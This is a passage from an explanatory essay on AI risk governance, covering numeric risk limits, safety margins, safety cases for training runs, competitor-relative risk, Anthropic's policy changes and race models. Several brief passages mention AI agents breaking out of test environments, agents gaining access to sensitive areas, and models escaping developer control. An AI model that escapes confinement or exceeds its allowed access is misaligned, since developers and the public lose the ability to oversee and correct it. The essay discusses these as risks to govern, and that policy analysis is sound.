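They then send 100 AI-written test emails, and eight get through. That result is about 15 times as likely with the weak filter as with the strong one. It raises the probability that the filter is weak from 20% to 79%, and the estimated number of clicks to about 460.

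The test cannot show how the attackers will respond to a better filter. They might phone employees instead, or combine emails with text messages and calls, which Jackson and colleagues see as a likely future threat. An analyst can add the attackers' choice of method to the diagram, with an arrow to it from the filter, but someone still has to guess the probabilities.

Phishing is also an unusually favourable case, because companies see enough of it to compare the network's estimates with what happens. Even so, Jackson and colleagues warn that security firms' reports may exaggerate threats that their products address. They also found no standard way to turn a model's test scores into probabilities.

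### What the EU Code requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires them to state criteria for accepting a risk and to apply those criteria with a safety margin, but leaves much of the choice of criteria to them. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin should allow for three kinds of error:

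- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The tests may have understated what it can do.
- Attackers may get round the safeguards or switch them off.

In the biological example, a developer with no margin would aim to stop 87.5% of the added risk, while one covering the whole 90% range would aim for 98%. Caputo and colleagues suggest a larger margin where measurements are poor, and a still larger one for the most dangerous systems. This is sensible, but a company that measures better can then use a smaller margin, so somebody outside the company should check the measurements.

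If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and reassess the risk, or else stop or withdraw the release. The Code also requires developers to explain in a report why they went ahead, monitor models after release and, under specified conditions, bring in independent assessors.

A developer does not have to state a risk as a probability. It may use a score such as "moderate", a combination such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros. This flexibility is reasonable for harms that nobody can count, but it makes companies hard to compare. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often left out the safety margin, and that some treated a threshold as a reason to stop while others took it as a signal to add safeguards.

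They also found little guidance on adding risks together. If a model just meets a limit of 0.001 successful attacks a year in each of ten scenarios, the total may reach 0.01 a year. Aviation regulators dealt with this by dividing an overall limit among 100 failure conditions, but AI developers have no agreed overall limit or list of scenarios.

### Safety cases, before and during training

A developer that cannot give a reliable probability can still set out its reasons for thinking a system is safe. Engineers in other industries call this a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) urges governments to encourage AI companies to write safety cases, and to consider using them to judge compliance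 with future regulation.

These proposals mostly concerned the decision to release a model. But an AI agent could break out of its test environment during training, before anyone decides to release it. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and EU rules, already covers some models used only internally.

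OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out guidelines for the training stage. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power will be hard.

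Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that OpenAI's documentation has to cover how the company trains the model to behave, confines it and monitors it. A colleague outside the team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The senior reviewers include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

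Most of these rules concern who can stop a run, and they don't require anyone to agree on a probability of disaster. The dissenting report is a good idea because reviewers who rely on the same document may all miss a flaw it leaves out. But the reviewers and the dissenter all work for a company that wants the model finished. The automatic pause depends less on anyone's willingness to stop, though a hurried employee can acknowledge an alert without dealing with it.

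Some researchers doubt that safety cases suit AI. Ziosi and colleagues note that safety cases, which engineers designed for mature technology, are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. In those conditions, a persuasive safety case could create a false sense of safety. AISI, which supports the approach, has acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to write a robust argument that a frontier AI system is safe, or even how to state the main claim. For now, a safety case is probably much more useful for helping people find weak assumptions than for proving that a system is safe.

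### Do the numbers do more harm than good?

Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to divide a budget. They cite Cox, who objects to multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence to estimate risk. His objections also apply when a developer assumes two attempts a year regardless of what its model can do.

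Jackson and colleagues are more worried about thresholds with no numbers. Words such as "meaningful" and "significant" let a company move the threshold without appearing to. A strict yes-or-no test also treats a model just below the threshold as safe.

Both complaints are justified, and they are reasons to publish the whole calculation instead of only its result. Outsiders learn little from a developer's report that its safeguards stop 87.5% of the added risk. If the developer also reports that it assumed two attempts a year, a government that knows of six can correct that assumption. A company that calls the risk "moderate" has also made an assumption about attempts, but outsiders can't tell what it is.

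### Who may accept the risk?

Caputo and colleagues argue that AI companies should not decide how much risk the public must bear, though they accept that companies know the technology best. Competition gives each company a reason to cut corners, and the pressure is greatest for the most capable models, which are also the most dangerous. In aviation, a public regulator sets the limit on catastrophic failures and the manufacturer has to meet it.

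California has taken a middle course with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose it, while public bodies check the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. It warns against both fixing bad rules too early and waiting until people are hurt. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

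*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have federal agencies publish hazard levels for AI within six months, with required safeguards for each, much as they already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, as bank examiners do in banks. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, wants to help the industry develop good practice and does not seek to impose requirements.

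The Californian approach is easier to defend for the measurements than for the limit itself. A company may well be the best judge of which test reveals a dangerous ability, but this does not help it decide whether one expected death a year is tolerable. Jackson and colleagues point out that most people have not chosen to face the risk of AI-enabled cyber attacks and have little influence over it. Public bodies are also better placed to estimate how many attacks will be attempted, since intelligence agencies know more than an AI company about who wants to attack. The agencies would have to share enough for the company to use, without revealing to attackers which plans they have discovered.

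A government may still make a poor decision. A regulator that depends on companies for expertise may come to share their view of what risk is tolerable, and officials may be tempted to approve a model for its economic benefits without saying how much risk they have accepted.

### When to revise a limit

A limit that made sense when a model came out may not make sense a year later. Caputo and colleagues recommend assessing a model again if a skilled new group of attackers appears, if somebody finds a better way to jailbreak it, or if new software makes it more capable. Continuing the biological example, these changes would alter what the safeguards have to achieve:

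| Change | Successful attacks added per year, without safeguards | Share safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.008 | 87.5% |
| Six groups try instead of two | 0.028 | 96% |
| New software raises the chance with AI help to 1% | 0.018 | 94% |
| Better public health measures halve every chance of success | 0.004 | 75% |
| The government halves the tolerated addition | 0.008 | 94% |

Only the last row changes how much harm the government tolerates. The other rows change the estimate, so the developer should be able to update its safeguards without reopening the political decision. A new jailbreak doesn't change the required share, but it may prevent the existing safeguards from achieving it.

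Counting attempted attacks is a better way to check the estimate than waiting for a successful one, because the original figures imply only one successful attack in a century, even with the model's help and no safeguards. If the true average were two attempts a year, the chance of six or more in any one year would be less than 2%, so a year with six known attempts should prompt a new estimate. The actual number may be higher still, because the authorities will not detect every attempt.

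OpenAI's guidelines say the company should begin a prepared plan to pause every affected training run if somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. The same week, OpenAI paused training of its newest models after growing reports that AI agents had gained access to sensitive areas and behaved unexpectedly, according to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

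Developers can also revise a limit for bad reasons, for instance because their next model is about to cross it. An early version of OpenAI's safety framework suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out important hacking tasks. A later version dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. There may have been a good reason, since productivity is hard to measure. But outsiders can judge such a change only if the developer publishes the old limit, the new one and the evidence that led it to switch.

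## How should one developer set its target when rivals take the same risk?

A limit on one developer's risk does not limit the total, which also depends on how many other developers there are and how careful they are. Suppose ten developers each run a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them causes it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096,

or about 9.6%. To hold the total to 1%, each would have to keep its own risk to about 0.1%. If only one developer did this and the other nine stayed at 1%, the total would fall from 9.6% to 8.7%. That developer would have removed nine tenths of its own risk, perhaps at great expense, and made the world less than one percentage point safer.

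### When one more developer hardly matters

One developer's contribution can look even smaller if disaster is likely anyway. Suppose several companies are trying to build an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. Each has an 80% chance of succeeding, and the first system built has only a 10% chance of being safe. Assume that a safe first system prevents any later disaster.

| Developers | Chance that somebody builds it | Chance of disaster | Added by the last developer |
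|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer can truthfully say that the risk would still be 86.4% without it. The other two can say the same, since any of them can count itself as the last. Measured this way, their three contributions add up to 8.64 percentage points of a total risk of 89.28%. If each company is responsible only for what it adds, nobody is responsible for the rest, even though all of the risk would disappear if all three stopped.

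Developers may also fail for the same reason, because they use similar methods. If the ten 1% risks came entirely from one shared flaw, either all ten developers would cause a catastrophe or none would, and the total risk would be 1% instead of 9.6%. A shared cause made an accident more likely with the chemical reactor's two shutdown channels, because both had to fail. Here one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, so for a given risk per developer, a shared cause makes it less likely that anybody fails.

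If half of each developer's risk is shared and half is its own, the total risk is about 5.4%, and a developer that drops out lowers it by about half a percentage point. If all of the risk is shared, dropping out doesn't lower the total. A developer that wants to do its part in keeping the total to 1% could therefore set its target anywhere from 0.1% to 1%, depending on how much of the risk is shared. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how much is shared.

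### Added compared with what?

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds compared with a stated baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider it generally sensible to assess marginal risk, partly because a difference in risk is easier to measure than the total. Their review for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, lists several baselines a developer might use, including human performance, the models available in some past year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

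The choice can decide whether a model passes. In the earlier biological example, there are two attempts a year, the limit is 0.001 extra successful attacks, and a new model raises the chance of success to 0.5%. Suppose the company's previous model had already raised it to 0.3%, and a rival sells an unprotected model that also raises it to 0.5%.

| Baseline | Chance of success at the baseline | Successful attacks the new model adds per year |
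|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1% | 0.008 |
| The company's previous model | 0.3% | 0.004 |
| The rival's unprotected model | 0.5% | 0 |

The new model is far over the limit by the first two baselines and uses up none of it by the third.

Other industries use marginal risk too. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. But Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. The nearest precedent they found is in virus research, where one more laboratory working on a virus that many already hold may add little risk. Unlike most AI developers, those laboratories are strictly regulated.

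### Six companies that look at their rivals

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks for advanced AI. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework had the most detailed conditions for lowering safeguards. If another developer released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own, but only if it had rigorously confirmed the facts and judged that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allowed weaker security for a model if it could do little more than public models that also had weaker security.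 Meta counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with tools already available, which might include a competitor's.

To justify lowering a safeguard on these grounds, a company has to show three things:

1. The rival's model really has the dangerous capability.
2. The rival's safeguards really are weaker.
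3. Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

It is hard for a company to establish how dangerous a rival's model is. Companies struggle to tell whether their own models have crossed a capability threshold, and they know less about anyone else's. A rival may exaggerate its model's abilities to attract customers and keep some of its safeguards secret. Both would make the rival look more dangerous than it is, and a company that wants to save money has little reason to check for either.

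The third point depends on what attackers do. Suppose ten developers each receive a tenth of all dangerous requests and block 90% of those they receive. One then weakens its safeguards and blocks only 40%. The other nine can keep blocking 90% or drop to just above 40%.

| Attackers who move to the weakest model | Requests that succeed if the other nine keep their safeguards | If the other nine drop to just above 40% |
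|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | about 60% |
| Half | 37.5% | about 60% |
| All | 60% | about 60% |

The argument for matching a careless rival holds only in the bottom row. Williams and colleagues doubt that attackers switch so easily. Attackers may not know which model is weakest, and running a model on their own computers can be expensive and awkward. They may also get more from two unprotected models than from one if the models are good at different things.

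The argument mostly fails for accidents, even if every attacker switches. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use one, so a second careless company harms more people. Likewise, two models that each have an independent 1% chance of escaping their developers' control are nearly twice as dangerous as one.

### Ten small steps

A company could pass all three tests every time and still help to raise the total a long way. Suppose each new release is 10% riskier than the riskiest model already on the market, which everyone agrees is a small increase. After ten releases the risk is

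1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times what it was at the start. It makes no difference whether one company makes all ten releases or ten companies make one each. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic. They distinguish it from a race to the bottom, in which one company's cut sets off several others at once.

A moving baseline also rewards small steps. If each model may be at most 10% riskier than its predecessor, a company can't release one that is 20% riskier, but it can reach the same level with two releases that are each about 9.5% riskier. A fixed baseline prevents this. Suppose no model may be more than 50% riskier than those of a given year. If each release is 10% riskier than the last, the fourth passes at 46% above the baseline and the fifth fails at 61%.

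Open-weight models make the baseline especially hard to lower again because nobody can recall them. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from the research group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing an open model with existing tools to find out what it adds. They would allow lighter checks for releases well below the frontier. They also warn that small increases in risk can compound across releases that each look acceptable, and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. This review is essential because each open release becomes one of the existing tools with which the next is compared, so total risk could keep rising even if every comparison showed only a small increase.

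### Anthropic's implied promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required the company to have stricter safeguards in place if a model crossed a capability threshold, or else pause development and release. The summary in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

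Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception from the start. The first version of its policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception considerably. It could now lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures, because the extra risk from Anthropic would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the whole policy was therefore conditional in principle, but that many people thought the promise to pause was binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

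On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the implied promise. Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It accepted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

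Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. It had expected a crossed threshold to be a clear signal that would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, and those tests were not good evidence that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but more powerful models were available before such studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and the company would eventually need safeguards that no company could achieve alone, such as RAND's top security level.

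Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises unconditionally to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Stronger measures, such as security against theft by most state agencies, are now recommendations to the industry.

Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. Under the new policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two policies might produce the same safeguards if companies had perfect information, but a company rarely knows what its rivals are doing, and when it doesn't, it keeps the safeguards it started with.

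### What Anthropic promises if its rivals are careful

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July and still current as of 2 December 2026, includes three promises that depend on competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or have helped to double the pace of AI progress.

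| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their level of protection, and to delay until it does |
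| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The table does not cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, or so secretive that Anthropic cannot tell whether it is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in this situation, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases outside the table. People would most want a developer to slow down in such a race, but the developer would also lose the most by doing so.

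The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report if it concludes that the industry's risk is high but wants to go ahead partly because its own marginal contribution is small. The report must explain how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major part in the decision, the report must be approved by both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern the company.

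Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. This is the most useful of these rules because it lets readers choose their own baseline. In the biological example, they would learn that the model adds nothing compared with a rival's model, but 0.008 attacks a year compared with no AI. But Anthropic makes the estimates itself, and it must arrange an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

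### Does dropping the promise make things worse?

Williams and Freund think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risk. Breaking the old promise would have brought public scrutiny. A pause would also have been costly, so it would have been a believable sign that the company took the danger seriously. If the company instead reports that the risk is too high but defends the release anyway, it will probably get less attention. They also worry that companies that copied the original policy will drop the promise too, without adopting the new reports.

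A much harsher public statement in November 2026 called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark, who signed the statement, and the American nonprofit he chairs, the Future of Life Institute, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

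Some objections do not depend on any forecast. People do not usually accept "others are doing it too" as a defence for endangering someone's life. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues give the example of a worker who develops a fatal cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five liable.

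Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy but became more positive after studying it. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and they think it is better to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company would not follow. The old policy also discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The company has not weakened any safeguard already in use, and its new reports cover some models that it uses only internally.

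Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a broader defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that a leading company can influence others to adopt safer practices. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in it. There is some evidence for this "race to the top". OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required something like them. But the same influence could spread a weaker policy. Amodei also concedes that being ahead, which strengthens this influence, speeds up the whole field.

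Part of this disagreement is about how rivals would react to a pause, and simple numbers can show how much depends on it. Suppose the first company to build a very powerful system determines how things turn out. A careful developer has a 60% chance of being first and a 1% chance of disaster if it is. A careless rival has the other 40% and a 5% chance of disaster. The total risk is

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%.

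If the careful developer pauses to improve its safeguards, its own risk falls to 0.5%, but so does its chance of being first, to 20%. The total is now

0.2 × 0.5% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.1%.

The pause has made the developer's system safer but the world more dangerous, as Anthropic's argument implies. But if the pause persuades the rival to improve its safeguards and cut its risk to 2%, the total risk falls to 1.7%. With these figures, the pause is worthwhile if it has more than about a 63% chance of persuading the rival.

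Nobody knows that chance, and it probably varies with the political climate. A pause by a company that looks alarmist might only encourage its rivals. A developer doing this calculation also assumes that it is the careful one. If two companies each believe that they are careful and the other is careless, at least one is wrong, but both will conclude that they must not pause.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). So a company can slow down without having promised to, as Anthropic had pointed out when it clarified the policy in April. But a pause in general release is narrower than the pause in development that the old policy implied, and Amodei still regards stopping development as neither feasible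 nor desirable.

### What models of races predict

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) mathematically models a race between rival developers. Each team has a level of ability and chooses how much safety to trade for speed. The fastest team wins, and the winner's level of safety is the chance that its system does not cause a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.3 on a scale where complete safety costs 1. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's safe victory at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the other team can let it win, which is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. It could instead cut its own safety to just under 0.3 and overtake, which is worth just under 0.3, so it does not bother. If the leader were any more careful, overtaking would pay. In general the leader can afford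 a safety level of

lead ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1, where enmity is how much worse a rival's victory is than one's own (0.5 in this example).

| Lead | Enmity | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead fits this model, since a large lead lets a developer be careful. The model also suggests that companies could reduce the danger by caring less about who wins, for instance by agreeing to share the benefits. Armstrong and colleagues found that additional teams can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, that better information about one another's abilities can too. A team that does not know how close its rival is may leave itself some margin, while one that knows it is slightly behind can work out exactly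 how much safety to give up.

The model is very simple, with one race, one winner and no government. It also leaves out the possibility that a developer that cut its safety to nothing might lose its customers and staff before it won. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe studied the same trade-off between safety and speed for rival states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022).

Kunreuther and Heal's *Interdependent Security* (2003) shows that careful actors can give up on safety even when they are not racing each other. In one of its examples, an airline can check every bag its own passengers bring and still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline, as happened to Pan Am over Lockerbie in 1988. The less the other airlines check, the less an airline gains from its own checks.

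The same could apply to AI developers. Suppose each of ten developers has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster that would cost every one of them £100 billion, and safeguards that remove its own risk cost £6 billion. If the other nine have safeguards, adding its own saves a developer £10 billion on average, so it does. If none of the others has them, there is a 61% chance that one of the nine will cause the disaster anyway. Its own safeguards then save it only

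0.1 × 0.9⁹ × £100 billion ≈ £3.9 billion,

so it leaves them out. Both situations are equilibria. Either everybody protects themselves or nobody does.

A regulator may not need to force all ten developers to act. If the regulator gets five of them to install safeguards, each of the other five has only four unprotected rivals. Safeguards are then worth £6.6 billion to each remaining developer, so it installs them voluntarily. Once all ten have safeguards, no developer wants to remove its own.

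In Armstrong and colleagues' race, by contrast, a team can win by breaking an agreement to be careful, so the agreement needs enforcement. AI developers probably face a mixture of the two problems. A disaster would hurt them all, which gives them a reason to keep an agreement, but being first is worth a great deal of money. A conditional promise like Anthropic's suits the luggage problem better, because there each side mainly needs reassurance that the others will do their part.

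### What a shared limit would need

Anthropic thinks its recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. If governments went further and set one limit for the whole industry, they would have to divide it among developers. They could give each developer an equal share, as in aviation. But if an eleventh developer joins ten that have 0.1% each, either the total rises to 1.1% or everyone's share shrinks. Existing companies might lobby to keep newcomers out. Dividing the limit works only for the part of the risk that each developer controls separately. If the danger comes from a method they all use, a rule about that method would do more good than separate allowances.

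Someone would also have to check that developers kept to their shares. No inspector can observe the difference between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of catastrophe, so the shares would have to be turned into checkable requirements, such as a level of security or a number of hours that a safeguard withstands attack. In an essay earlier in the autumn, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun to do this, and Amodei says a White House accord recommends similar steps for the industry.

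If Armstrong and colleagues are right, companies may behave worse when they learn exactly how far ahead of or behind their rivals they are, so such evaluators should be careful what they pass on. Companies still need to know that their rivals' safeguards are real, and Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead requires evidence of that lead. The evaluators could address this by telling a company only whether the condition for a delay has been met.

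To deter cheating, the penalty would have to be large compared with the prize, as it would for a state tempted to build a secret bomb. If being first is worth £100 billion and a developer caught cheating loses £10 billion, inspectors would have to catch at least 91% of cheats. A heavier loss, perhaps because the company could no longer buy chips or sell its models, would lower that figure.

A rule about timing may be easier to enforce than a limit on risk, because a regulator can check a date. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to include speed limits on AI that improves itself. He has also called for a mandatory 60-to-90-day pause after a company trains a new frontier model, according to РБК's *Глава Anthropic Дарио Амодеи назвал пять принципов для «ограничения скорости» самосовершенствования ИИ* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15,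 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027.

If every developer has to wait 90 days, the leader keeps its lead, so the main argument against a pause by one company does not apply, except to developers in countries without the rule. For that problem, Amodei proposes that the United States work with China on AI safety while continuing to restrict exports of advanced technology to it. The restrictions are meant to preserve the American lead, which in the race model would let American companies be more careful. But they may also increase enmity, and if enmity grows in the same proportion as the lead, the leader can be no more careful than before.
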